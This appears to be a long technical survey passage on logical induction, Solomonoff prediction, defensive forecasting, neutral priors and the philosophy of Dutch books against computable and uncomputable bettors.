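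Admitting limit-computable worlds adds some of these extensions but still excludes the truths of arithmetic. If P gives a world x positive probability, then from some point on P(sₙ) stays below 1.5·P(x). Every later bit of x then has a conditional probability above 2/3, so a program that can consult P can compute the rest of x. A limit-computable P can therefore give positive probability only to limit-computable worlds. The sequence of all arithmetical truths is not limit-computable, so the limit beliefs give it probability zero. When the prices are frozen, a version of Diffractor's trader that goes through strings of truth values has unbounded peaks in that world.

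Partial descriptions of a world give a better result. If a program can list the sentences of a consistent theory that includes the axioms, then by uniform non-dogmatism the set A of worlds where all these sentences are true has some positive probability ε under the limit beliefs. By the averaging argument used for a single world, at frozen prices a trader who risks at most b is ahead by at most b(1 − ε)/ε on average over A. So there is no day on which it is ahead by more than this in every world in A. If it trades only in sentences that the theory settles, its value is the same in every world in A, so the bound holds in each of them.

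This suggests a usable form of the restriction. For each listable, consistent theory, a trader's gain is only the amount by which the trader is ahead in every world that fits the theory. A trader is an exploiter if this gain grows without bound for some such theory. The limit beliefs of a logical inductor pass this test when frozen. A reasoner that gives Con(PA) a price of zero fails it, because a trader can collect free shares of Con(PA) and gain without limit in worlds where Con(PA) is true. The test therefore keeps some of the Occamian side of the criterion, which the natural reading of Demski's weak criterion loses because it uses only the theory given by the axioms.

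### Where universal prediction fails

Giving every computable world positive probability ensures that the reasoner learns to predict each of them. When a computable measure μ generates the bits, the predictions of M converge to those of μ with μ-probability 1, as Solomonoff proved, but not in every Martin-Löf random world. Hutter and Muchnik measure the gap between the two predictions by the Hellinger distance,

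h = (√M(0|s) − √μ(0|s))² + (√M(1|s) − √μ(1|s))².

If M(s) ≥ w·μ(s) for every s, the expected number of rounds with h ≥ ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε. With w at one millionth and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 rounds.

The exceptions are surprising because randomness itself can be defined using M. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when M(sₙ)/μ(sₙ) stays bounded. Hutter and Muchnik proved that convergence fails for at least one universal semimeasure when μ is the fair-coin measure. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended this result to every universal mixture, meaning every weighted sum over a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

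Their simpler proof builds a sequence α bit by bit. The nth bit is 0 if the weight M gives the resulting string is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. The string before the nth bit has weight at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, so if adding a 0 would give a weight above 2⁻ⁿ, adding a 1 gives a weight below it. The weight therefore never exceeds the fair-coin probability, and α is Martin-Löf random.

A program can confirm that a 0 would be too heavy, but never that it is light enough. It can therefore approximate a second semimeasure ν, which equals M on strings where every 1 appears in a position where a 0 is confirmed too heavy, and is zero on all other strings. The two agree along α. But whenever the next bit of α is 0, ν gives no weight to a 1 and so loses all the weight M gives it. Since ν is one component of the mixture M, part of this loss appears in M too. Infinitely often, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add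 up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount, so they cannot both converge to 1/2.

A harder proof shows that even the probability M gives to the bit that actually comes next fails to converge to 1/2 on α. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one by Lattimore and Hutter, from the fair coin to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition. In 2013 it was still an open question whether a universal semimeasure that is not a mixture could converge in every Martin-Löf random world.

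The predictions of every universal semimeasure do converge when the bits are random even relative to a halting oracle. Hutter and Muchnik also construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure whose predictions converge in every Martin-Löf random world, but it is not universal.

These failures do not affect the bound for computable worlds, since no Martin-Löf random sequence of fair coin tosses is computable. They also do not let a bettor who believes the coin is fair win without limit. M gives every string at least a fixed fraction c of its fair-coin probability, so this bettor can never hold more than 1/c times its starting capital when betting against the rescaled prices. A reasoner can therefore limit the winnings of a bettor who has the right probabilities without converging to those probabilities itself.

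### Sterkenburg's doubts about universality

Sterkenburg examines two senses in which M might provide a universal method of prediction. The first is optimality, which means predicting almost as well as every other method on any data. If each prediction incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the method gave to the actual bit, then M's total loss exceeds that of a method it dominates with constant w by at most log(1/w). This is the logarithmic form of the bound on the fair-coin bettor, and it assumes nothing about where the data come from.

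The difficulty is deciding which methods count as competitors. M dominates the lower semicomputable semimeasures, but its own predictions are only limit-computable. If limit-computable predictions are admissible, the competition should include every limit-computable method, and by the diagonal argument none of these is optimal among them. If only computable predictions are admissible, M itself is not a competitor. Sterkenburg also doubts that an approximation of unknown accuracy is much use to someone who has to predict now.

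The second sense is reliability, or finding the truth whatever it is. M's predictions converge with probability 1 if a computable measure generates the data, but Sterkenburg sees no reason why nature should be limited to computable measures. People may be unable to use uncomputable methods of prediction, but that is no evidence about which sequences can occur.

The bound for frozen prices avoids the first difficulty because it holds against every trader and does not compare the reasoner with other methods. It still faces the second, because counting gains only in computable worlds protects a reasoner only if its world is computable, and an infinite sequence of fair coin flips is computable with probability zero.

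## Prices that no continuous bettor can beat

The previous section's bounds protect a reasoner only in worlds to which its prior gives positive probability. A reasoner can also defend itself in every world by setting its prices in response to the bettors it faces. If a bettor's stake varies continuously with the price, then at some price the bettor cannot gain, whatever happens next. The algorithm for logical induction depends on this fact, and so does Leonid Levin's proof that some priors make every world count as random.

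### One price and many prices

Suppose that before the reasoner prices the next bit, a bettor announces a rule S. At price p it will buy S(p) tickets, where a negative number means selling. Its gain is S(p)(x − p) if the bit turns out to be x. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, show that if S is continuous, the reasoner can always keep this gain from being positive:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the reasoner quotes that price and the bettor does not trade.
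- If S is positive at every price, the reasoner quotes 1, and the bettor pays £1 for tickets that pay at most £1.
- If S is negative at every price, the reasoner quotes 0, and the bettor gives its tickets away.

There are no other cases, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another is zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem.

For example, suppose one bettor thinks the chance of a 1 is 0.7 and buys 10(0.7 − p) tickets at price p, while another thinks it is 0.4 and buys 20(0.4 − p). Together they buy 15 − 30p tickets, which is zero at p = 0.5, so the reasoner quotes 0.5. At that price the first bettor buys two tickets and the second sells two, so one wins what the other loses.

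The same method works against a countable list of bettors who never go into debt. As in Ville's theorem, a combined bettor gives the ith strategy a share 2⁻ⁱ of its capital. If the combined stake is continuous, the reasoner can keep the combined capital from ever rising, so the ith strategy never holds more than 2ⁱ times its starting money. This guarantee holds no matter where the bits come from.

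Pricing many sentences at once requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a closed box to itself leaves some point unmoved. Let p be a list of prices and Sᵢ(p) the number of shares the bettor buys in sentence i. Consider the map that changes each price pᵢ to

pᵢ + Sᵢ(p), cut off at 0 and 1.

The map raises the price of whatever the bettor buys and lowers the price of whatever the bettor sells. If the map leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each sentence the bettor either does not trade, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. The bettor therefore gains nothing under any assignment of truth values, including logically impossible ones. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to forecasts with infinitely many dimensions.

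In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) credits the idea to Levin, who stated it in different terms in the 1970s. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Akimichi Takemura first proved a version for betting games in 2004.

### The bettor that switches at one half

The bettor from Putnam's argument, which always backs the cheaper outcome, buys tickets at any price below 1/2 and sells them at 1/2 or above. Its demand jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero, so no price stops it from gaining.

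Philip Dawid used the same jump to show that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated in every world. Let each bit be 1 if the forecast for it is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. On days with forecasts below 1/2, the bit is always 1, so the forecasts are too low by more than 1/2 on average. On the other days the bit is always 0, so the forecasts are too high by at least 1/2 on average. At least one of these two groups is infinite, and the forecaster is not calibrated on it. Vovk and Shafer report that Dawid, David Oakes and Mark Schervish concluded from such examples in 1985 that no computable theory can give good probabilities for many sequences.

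One remedy is for the forecaster to draw its price at random. Suppose it quotes 0.499 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the bettor buys one ticket at the lower price or sells one at the higher. If the bit is 1, the bettor gains £0.501 by buying and loses £0.50 by selling. If the bit is 0, the bettor loses £0.499 by buying and gains £0.50 by selling. The average gain is £0.0005 either way, and moving the two prices closer together reduces it.

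Vovk derives this remedy from the continuous case. The forecaster first smooths the bettor's rule by averaging it over nearby prices, then finds a price at which the smoothed rule cannot gain, and draws one of the nearby prices at random, using the averaging weights as probabilities. For a single bit, two prices are enough, and they can be as close together as we like. Vovk also describes a second bettor, who bets at fair odds on which price the forecaster will draw. For any ε > 0, the forecaster can ensure that the first bettor's capital is never more than 1 + ε times the second's. The first bettor can therefore win without limit only if the second does too, which would mean that the draws do not look random.

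Randomizing protects the forecaster only if the next bit does not depend on the price the forecaster draws. But the truth of a sentence about the reasoner's own prices may depend on that price.

The other remedy is to admit only continuous bettors. Vovk and Shafer argue that the bettor who switches at 1/2 is not computable anyway. A program that reads a price through better and better approximations can never confirm that the price is exactly 1/2, so it cannot always decide whether to buy or sell. Any computable bettor that reads prices through approximations is continuous. But if the reasoner prints its prices as exact fractions, a program can compare them with 1/2, and the switching bettor becomes computable. Logical inductors use exact fractions, so Garrabrant and colleagues have to require continuity as well as polynomial running time.

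A forecaster can set prices that no continuous bettor can beat, even in Dawid's world. Vovk and colleagues show that a suitable forecaster's prices converge to 1/2 there. A continuous bettor must treat a price just below 1/2 almost the same as 1/2 itself, so it cannot profit from knowing that the next bit depends on whether the price is below 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly prove that a logical inductor's prices converge to 1/2 for sentences that are true if and only if their own price on day n is below 1/2.

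### Forecasts built from a betting strategy

Defensive forecasting, a method from Vovk and colleagues, turns any continuous betting strategy into a way of making forecasts, but a weak strategy produces useless forecasts. For example, if the bettor only checks whether the average error tends to zero, the forecaster can quote 1 whenever the sum of past outcomes exceeds the sum of past forecasts, and 0 whenever it falls short. The total error then never exceeds 1 in absolute value, even though every forecast is 0 or 1 and many may be wrong.

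A better strategy checks for errors near each price. In a simplified version, the bettor's demand at price p for the nth bit is

S(p) = Σ exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²)·(xᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds i. Errors made at prices close to p count almost fully, and errors made at distant prices count for almost nothing. If ones were more frequent than forecast at prices near p, the bettor buys at p. The forecaster searches for a price where S is zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1.

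Vovk and colleagues tried this with σ = 0.01 and ten halvings per forecast. On 1,000 random bits from a fair coin, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and rose again during the ones, but stayed near 0.5 for a while on the way up.

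Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may ignore useful information, such as today's air pressure when forecasting rain. The remedy is again to guard against a stronger bettor, whose stakes also depend on that information.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) generalizes the method to a vector of errors. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that the new error vector does not, on average, point in the direction of the accumulated total. If each error vector has length at most M, the squared length of the total grows by at most about M² per round. After T rounds the total's length is typically at most about M√T, so after 10,000 rounds the average error is at most about M/100. With randomized forecasts, the method also works for discontinuous tests, including those needed to predict quantiles.

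Because defensive forecasts succeed whatever happens, Vovk and Shafer suggest that we might call them "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future." But if a bettor has good predictions of its own, a forecaster cannot keep quoting very different prices without making that bettor rich. How informative the forecasts are about the future therefore depends on which bettors the forecaster has to keep from getting rich.

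### The logical induction algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues use the same idea against all polynomial-time traders. Only traders with bounded losses can count as exploiters, but the algorithm cannot know in advance which traders these are, or what the bounds are. It therefore runs many copies of each trader with different budgets. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, so trader k joins on day k.
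2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy with budget b repeats the trader's orders, scaled down if necessary so that its value cannot fall below −b in any plausible world. If the trader's own value has already reached −b in some plausible world, the copy stops for good.
3. It adds up the orders of all the copies, giving trader k's copy with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
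4. It searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under every assignment of truth values.

Step 3 is a finite calculation even though there are infinitely many copies. A trader can lose only a limited amount in n days, so all copies with large enough budgets place the same order. The search in step 4 always succeeds because, by Brouwer's theorem, there are prices at which the combined order gains nothing, and by continuity, fractions close enough to those prices allow only a tiny gain.

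The combined trader can therefore be at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 ahead. All the copies together can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b·2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b. Suppose that from day k on, trader k's value never falls as low as −b. Its copy with budget b then places the same orders, so 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times the trader's gain is at most $3. The trader can therefore gain at most 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, so it does not exploit the market. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, this limit is $98,304.

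Theorems affect the prices only through the budgets. Before a sentence has a proof, a trader that keeps buying it risks losing everything in worlds where the sentence is false, and the trader's copies eventually run out of money. Once the deductive process outputs the sentence, those worlds are no longer plausible, so the copies still trading can keep buying, which drives the price toward 1.

The algorithm searches by trying one list of prices after another, so it is mainly useful for proving that logical inductors exist. It also doesn't protect frozen prices, because it computes each day's prices in response to that day's orders. A constant list of prices would have to withstand every day's orders.

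### A prior for which every world is random

Levin applied the fixed-point argument to whole priors. The reasoner starts with a single prior P and updates it, and the aim is to choose P so that no bettor in a large class wins without limit in any world.

The bettors here take the form of tests that depend on the prior as well as the world. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*, explain such **uniform tests**. A uniform test is a function t(P, x) with values from 0 to infinity that meets two conditions:

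- A program that reads better and better approximations of P and more and more bits of x can approximate t(P, x) from below.
- For every P, the average of t(P, x) over all worlds x, weighted by P, is at most 1.

A large test value is evidence against P, and a world x is random for P if every uniform test is finite at (P, x). If P is computable, the worlds random for P are the Martin-Löf random worlds. Some uniform tests are universal, meaning they are at least a constant fraction of every other uniform test. A prior P is **neutral** if some universal test t satisfies t(P, x) ≤ 1 in every world x.

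If a program can approximate a bettor's capital from below by reading approximations of the prices, we can turn the bettor into a uniform test. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, the test adds 2ᵏ if the bettor's capital ever exceeds 4ᵏ. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, so the average of the test is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Against a neutral prior, the test stays below some constant, so the same upper limit holds for the bettor's capital in every world.

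*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) proves that neutral priors exist. The idea is clearest with two worlds, x and y. Let P give x probability q and y probability 1 − q. The average of t under P is at most 1, so t is at most 1 in at least one world. Let F be the set of q for which t(P, x) ≤ 1, and G the set for which t(P, y) ≤ 1. Together they cover the interval from 0 to 1, with 1 in F and 0 in G. Both sets are closed, because if t exceeds 1, a program can confirm this from finitely many approximations, so t also exceeds 1 for all priors close enough to P. Two nonempty closed sets that cover an interval must overlap, so for some q, t is at most 1 in both worlds.

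For three or more worlds, Sperner's lemma shows that the corresponding closed sets share a point. The space of all priors on sequences of bits is compact, so if every finite collection of these closed sets has a common point, the whole collection does too, and that point is a neutral prior.

The set of outcomes must be compact to guarantee that a neutral prior exists. Gács shows that no prior is neutral if the outcome can be any natural number. A test can take the value k whenever P assigns probability greater than 1 − 2⁻ᵏ to the numbers below the outcome. For every prior, that probability approaches 1 as the outcome increases, so the test grows without bound. Adding "infinity" as an outcome makes the set compact, and a neutral prior then exists.

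### Why this does not contradict Ville's theorem

For any given world of probability zero, Ville's theorem guarantees a martingale that wins without limit there, and a neutral prior has uncountably many such worlds. Day and Miller, in *Randomness for Non-Computable Measures*, show how to find such a world from a representation of the prior, a list of approximations that determines it. A program reads the list and extends a string by two bits at a time. At least one of the four extensions has no more than a quarter of the string's probability, and the program takes the first one whose probability looks low enough. After i steps the string has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁱ, so a bettor who reads the same list can win without limit.

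But the same prior has many representations, and with another list, a different extension may look light enough first, so the program builds a different world. The switching bettor makes the same kind of jump at one half. A uniform test has to give the same value whichever list it reads, so it cannot copy this bettor. Day and Miller prove that a world is random under uniform tests exactly when at least one representation of the prior gives bettors no way to win there. A neutral prior has such a representation for each world, although no single representation works for all worlds.

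Uncomputable priors, unlike computable ones, also have the weakness that their prices can reveal the world. In what amounts to one of Gács's examples, p is a number below 1/2 whose binary digits are random for a fair coin, and a prior gives the first bit probability p of being 1 and treats all later bits as fair coin tosses. This prior gives every string at least 2p times its fair-coin probability, but in the world that consists of the digits of p, a bettor can read every later bit off the price of the first one. By contrast, if one computable prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under another computable prior, the first is safe in every world where the second is.

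A neutral prior avoids the problem by giving positive probability to every world that can be computed from its prices. Day and Miller prove that a world has positive probability under a neutral prior if and only if every representation of the prior computes it. They also show that at least one of these worlds is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, so a reasoner with a neutral prior gives positive probability to a particular patternless sequence of coin tosses.

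### How hard neutral priors are to compute

No neutral prior is computable. Day and Miller prove the stronger result that no neutral prior has a least Turing degree, meaning a representation that can be computed from every other. If a neutral prior had such a representation, we could use it to build a world as above in which some bettor wins. A bettor with any other representation could first compute this one and then win in the same way, so the world would not be random for the prior, which contradicts neutrality. The result covers computable priors because a computable prior has a computable representation, which can be computed from any other.

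Neutral priors are not much harder to compute than this requires. For a suitable universal test, a program that reads a representation that does not give a neutral prior can rule it out after finitely many bits. An oracle has PA degree if it can compute a member of every nonempty set of sequences that a program can define by ruling out nonmembers in this way. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, because any complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic provides such an oracle. Every oracle of PA degree therefore computes a neutral prior. Conversely, every representation of a neutral prior computes some oracle of PA degree.

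It follows from Day and Miller's result that some neutral prior is limit-computable, although this is not one of their theorems. By the low basis theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, every nonempty set of the kind just described has a low member. A sequence is low if a halting oracle can solve the halting problem even for programs that consult the sequence. A halting oracle can therefore compute any low sequence, and anything it can compute is limit-computable. So some neutral prior has a limit-computable representation.

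### Tests that propose a rival prior

Canel (2026), in *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, describes tests in a way that brings out their link with betting. The September 2026 paper defines a test T as a rule that takes bounds on the probabilities of finitely many strings under P and returns lower bounds for a rival semimeasure. More information about P can only raise these lower bounds. Applied to everything there is to know about P, the rule gives a semimeasure T(P). The prior passes the test if

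P(s) ≥ T(P)(s) for every string s.

A bettor who starts with at most £1 and follows the rival's probabilities has capital T(P)(s)/P(s) after s. Passing the test means this bettor never has more than £1. Passing it weakly means the bettor's capital has some upper limit that holds in every world.

Canel proves that every test has a prior that passes it. If the test depends only on strings up to some length, the problem involves finitely many prices, and Kakutani's theorem, a version of Brouwer's theorem for maps that send each point to a convex set of points, solves it. As the length increases, the sets of successful priors shrink, but by compactness some prior belongs to all of them. Canel also uses the theorem to prove the existence of Gibbs measures, which describe physical systems in equilibrium at a given temperature.

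Some tests return the same rival whatever P is. If that rival gives probability 1 to a single world, a prior passes weakly only if it gives that world positive probability. A neutral prior passes a test that is universal among those a program can carry out, so it gives positive probability to every computable world and gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its fair-coin probability.

This also shows how neutral priors relate to the universal semimeasure M, which dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure but is not a probability measure. A neutral prior is a probability measure, and it dominates a larger class, which contains every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below when given rising approximations of the prior. Two measures have the same enumeration degree if a program can turn rising approximations of either one into rising approximations of the other.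 In Canel's terms, a neutral prior is a maximal semimeasure in its own enumeration degree.

The theorem holds even for tests that are not computable. Canel shows that for any countable family of tests, there is a single test at least as hard as each of them, up to a constant factor. Some prior therefore weakly passes them all. A criterion could admit bettors with halting oracles and still have a prior that meets it in every world, as long as there are only countably many bettors and they respond to prices as Canel's tests do. Computability affects how hard such a prior is to find, but not whether it exists. Countability does matter, because a family with a separate test for every world would require the prior to give positive probability to uncountably many worlds, which no prior can do.

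All of this assumes that the reasoner updates. Diffractor's trader exploits any constant prices, including those of a reasoner that never updates its neutral prior. Under a neutral prior, the set of worlds where the trader's value has no upper bound has positive probability. The average of its highest value is therefore infinite, whereas a uniform test must have an average of at most 1.

### Interval prices

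A reasoner can also protect itself by quoting two prices, buying tickets at a lower price a and selling them at a higher price b. Gert de Cooman and Jasper De Bock develop a theory of randomness for these interval forecasts in *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2022). A world is random for a sequence of intervals if no bettor in the chosen class wins without limit by buying at the upper prices and selling at the lower ones. Widening the intervals makes every bet worse for the bettor, so it never makes the reasoner less safe.

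Suppose a coin's chance of landing 1 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Almost every sequence it produces is random for the constant interval from 0.3 to 0.7, but not for any narrower constant interval. A single price that changes with each toss would be more informative here. But de Cooman and De Bock also prove that some sequences are random for a constant interval but not for any more precise computable forecasts.

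The bettor from Putnam's argument can still beat a reasoner that quotes intervals narrower than the full range from 0 to 1. If the reasoner always quotes 0.1 and 0.9, a bettor who stakes everything on 1 multiplies its capital by 1/0.9 each time the bit is 1, so it gains 11 percent per bit in the world of all ones. For any interval from a to b, staking everything on the right bit multiplies the capital by 1/b if the bit is 1 and by 1/(1 − a) if it is 0. In a world that always produces the bit with the larger factor, the bettor's capital grows without limit unless the intervals approach the full range quickly enough. De Cooman and De Bock show that in a typical world, in the topological sense that Belot uses, no constant interval except the full range is safe.

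At the full range, a ticket costs £1 to buy and sells for nothing, so no bettor can ever gain in any world. These prices are computable and can stay fixed forever. But they contain no information, since a reasoner would quote the same prices for "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation.

Narrower frozen intervals stop only some traders. Suppose the reasoner prices each bit between 0.4 and 0.6 and treats the bits as independent, so a string of length m costs up to 0.6ᵐ to buy and sells for as little as 0.4ᵐ. Diffractor's trader then recovers only about $0.30 of each dollar it spends on strings of length 3, and its losses grow without bound. A trader that never sells avoids the loss from reselling. If it buys one share in "the first n bits are all 1" for each n, it spends $1.50 in total, and its gains are unlimited in the world where every bit is 1.

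## Reasons for and against ignoring uncomputable bettors

Some priors protect an agent even against bettors with halting oracles, but no program can compute such a prior. Whether this counts against a criterion that requires such a prior depends on whether a norm of rationality may demand something no finite agent can do.

### What a norm can demand

Belot (2024) argues in *Unprincipled* that an account of rationality for people and the machines they build should not require them to solve the halting problem. Belot thinks this is no better than requiring them to square the circle, which would make the account unsatisfactory. Belot cites the philosopher John Earman as a dissenter.

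Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* builds a research program on a similar premise. Its agents hold and update probabilities as Bayesians do, but a computer program must be able to carry out their reasoning. The theory ignores limits on time and memory. If no program could satisfy a norm, no real agent could either, and Lopez-Wild concludes that real agents have no duty to satisfy it, though doing so would not be wrong.

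Guarding only against computable bettors is a middle position in an existing debate. Jennifer Carr defends studying ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. Carr objects that theories of limited reasoners excuse some weaknesses, such as a small memory, but not others, such as implicit bias, and have no privileged way to draw the line. David Thorstad replies that an agent's fixed cognitive architecture determines where the line falls, and accepts that what is rational then varies from agent to agent. Computability sets the same limit for all agents, including dogs, as Lopez-Wild notes.

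So far the argument restricts only the agent. The natural extension to bettors, ignoring those that no computable agent could withstand, excludes some computable bettors too. Suppose a program sets prices on sentences, and for each n take a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below $0.50. A bettor with enough time can run the program in advance and work out whether the sentence is true. It buys a share at less than $0.50 if the sentence is true, sells one at $0.50 or more if the sentence is false, and waits for a proof before betting again. It makes at least $0.50 on each bet. Continuity does not stop this, because the bettor computes the price itself and its order does not depend on the price it reads.

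No computable market can withstand every computable trader. The requirement that a criterion be attainable is therefore a reason to guard against traders weaker than the market, as the logical induction criterion does, but not a reason to single out the class of all computable traders. Putnam's diagonal argument leads to the same conclusion for priors on bit sequences.

### What computability does to an agent's probabilities

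According to Lopez-Wild's main theorem, no program can compute probabilities that add up for finitely many outcomes but violate countable additivity, which requires them to add up for infinitely many as well. One example is the fair lottery over all the natural numbers that De Finetti wanted to allow, in which each number has probability zero but some number is certain to win.

Suppose a program must estimate the probability of a set of numbers to within 1/4, and learns about the set only from answers to the questions "is 1 in it?", "is 2 in it?" and so on. For the set of all numbers, every answer is yes and the probability is 1, so after some finite number of answers, say 500, the program must output at least 3/4. The set of numbers from 1 to 500 gives the same 500 answers, so the program outputs the same estimate for it, even though its probability is zero.

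The general proof works the same way. A program computes its output to any given precision from finitely many answers. If the sets A₁, A₂, … grow to a set A, any finite list of answers about A eventually holds for Aₙ as well, so P(Aₙ) must converge to P(A). For finitely additive probabilities, this convergence is equivalent to countable additivity.

The result depends on how the program receives the set, which Lopez-Wild recognizes as the obvious point to question in the proof. The preprint's encoding gives the program too much information, because it can include facts such as "contains every number above 1". A program could wait for such a fact, or for one showing that the set is finite, and so compute the lottery's probabilities for every set that is finite or leaves out only finitely many numbers. The theorem holds if the program gets only answers about whether individual numbers are in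 the set, which is also the more realistic assumption about how an agent learns.

Ville's theorem and the convergence theorems assume countable additivity, so it matters whether an agent must accept it. The usual Dutch book argument for it requires infinitely many bets, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody could place and settle them all. Lopez-Wild's theorem does not require a bettor, and *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (Lopez-Wild 2026) also defends the betting argument, arguing that a standard objection to it conflates different notions of convergence.

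A computable agent may also be unable to follow the rule for updating. Lopez-Wild cites a 2019 result by Ackerman, Freer and Roy that conditional probabilities are not always computable, although a program can always update a computable prior on a finite string of positive probability. There are still no computable versions of the Dutch book theorems, so the research program has not yet established which bettors a computable agent has to guard against.

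### What the bookie may know

Another argument for the restriction concerns what the bettor knows. Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that whether a Dutch book reveals irrationality depends on what the bookie has to know. Against prices that break the rules of probability, the bookie typically needs to know only the prices. In an example from William Talbott, a woman is 99 percent sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten and will give it a probability of 10 percent, since she eats spaghetti about every ten days. It isn't irrational for her to expect to forget. A bookie can plan bets around the change, but may need information that she will no longer have.

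According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when bets take place at different times, the standard arguments also require an algorithm for placing them to be available at the outset. An uncomputable bettor has no such algorithm, and its bets can carry information that no agent could work out from the prices and the bits so far. On this view, it wins because it has extra information, like a card player who has seen the other hands.

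However, equal knowledge is a stricter condition than computability. For every computable world, some computable bettor stakes everything on the right bit each time, and this bettor knows more than an agent who does not know which program generates the bits. The agent could at least run the right program if it found it, so requiring bettors to be computable limits their knowledge to what the agent could have known in principle.

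It is also unclear whether the significance of a Dutch book depends on what the bookie knows. In an example by David Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly. He is right not to trust that future belief, yet a bookie who knows no more than he does can exploit the difference between his present and future beliefs. If a Dutch book reveals an inconsistency, that inconsistency exists whether or not anyone knows about it, just as beliefs that contradict an undiscovered theorem are already inconsistent.

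Richard Pettigrew proposes counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every world that is possible for all the agent knows. Under this test, a person is not irrational merely for having less than full confidence in a necessary truth they have been unable to establish. However, the test depends on the agent's knowledge rather than on what any program could compute.

### Belot on chance

Requiring norms to be attainable can rule out principles that seem reasonable. Belot's example combines two views of the philosopher David Lewis. One is that facts about chance reduce to patterns in a world's history, so that a world's chance law is the theory that best balances simplicity against information about that history. The other is that rational belief defers to chance. Let Λ be the set of worlds whose chance law is λ. Belot's version of deference requires that, for every law λ and every event A,

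P(A | Λ) = λ(A).

A prior P can defer in this way only if there are countably many laws, each law gives probability 1 to the worlds it governs, and P is a weighted average that gives every law a positive weight. The average may also include a part for worlds without a chance law. If a law λ has weight c, then P(s) ≥ c·λ(s) for every string s, so a bettor who knows the chances can never hold more than 1/c times its starting capital.

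Belot tests five simple theories of chance. The table's last column replaces deference with a weaker requirement, that the prior's predictions for the next bit converge to the chances with probability 1 under each law.

| What the theory counts as a world's chance law | Can any prior defer? | Can a computable prior defer? | Can a computable prior learn the next-bit chances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of that world's exact sequence | No | No | No |
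| The same, but only for computable sequences | Yes | No | No |
| Tosses of a coin whose bias is the world's share of zeros | No | No | Yes |
| The same, but only if that share is a computable number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Certainty for computable sequences; for others, a coin with a computable bias | Yes | No | No |

The first and third theories have uncountably many laws, so no prior can give every law positive weight. Putnam's argument rules out computable priors for the second and fifth. Ruling them out for the fourth takes a further step, which uses a theorem by Christopher Porter. If a computable prior gave positive weight to every coin with a computable bias, one could construct another computable prior that gives positive probability to the binary digits of each bias. That prior would learn to predict every computable sequence, which no computable prior can do.

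Laplace's rule satisfies the weaker requirement for every coin, but it does not limit what a bettor can win. If half of the first 10,000 tosses of a fair coin are heads, a bettor who knows the coin is fair will have turned £1 into about £80 by betting at the rule's prices. The bettor's capital grows without limit, roughly with the square root of the number of tosses. Belot's results imply that for every computable prior, there is a coin with a computable bias on which a bettor who knows the bias has a positive chance of winning without limit.

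*That Does Not Compute* (Belot 2023) considers several ways to avoid the problem. Giving up countable additivity does not help, because some countably additive prior would agree with the new prior on the price of each finite string and still give every computable sequence positive probability. Requiring deference only to laws that the prior considers possible is too weak for Belot, since a reasoner could then be certain from the start that a coin is fair and never learn otherwise. A theory could instead recognize only a family of laws that some program can learn. This fits Lewis's preference for simple laws, but the cutoff is arbitrary, because adding finitely many computable sequences to a learnable family leaves it learnable.

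### Safety from real adversaries

Arguments about uncomputable bettors often conflate two aims. A reasoner may want to protect its money from the opponents it will actually meet, or it may use an imagined bettor to find patterns that its prices don't reflect.

If a rationality criterion is meant to protect an AI reasoner from losing money, a bettor's computability is a poor measure of the threat. Suppose a cheat uses a hidden camera to see each coin toss before betting on it. At even odds, the cheat can turn £1 into £1,024 in ten tosses by staking everything each time. The camera is an ordinary device, but if the sequence of tosses is uncomputable, no program that reads only the earlier tosses could keep placing the same bets. A criterion that guards only against computable bettors therefore ignores the cheat.

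A bettor can also win by luck. Someone who guesses ten tosses at random has one chance in 1,024 of doing as well as the cheat, so among a few thousand such bettors, some probably will. Ville's inequality limits how often this happens when the prices are right, whether or not the strategy is computable.

Real opponents also place only finitely many bets. For any finite record of bets, a program that stored the record in a table would have placed the same bets. So nobody could ever establish that an opponent's strategy was uncomputable, and ignoring uncomputable strategies excludes no loss that could actually occur.

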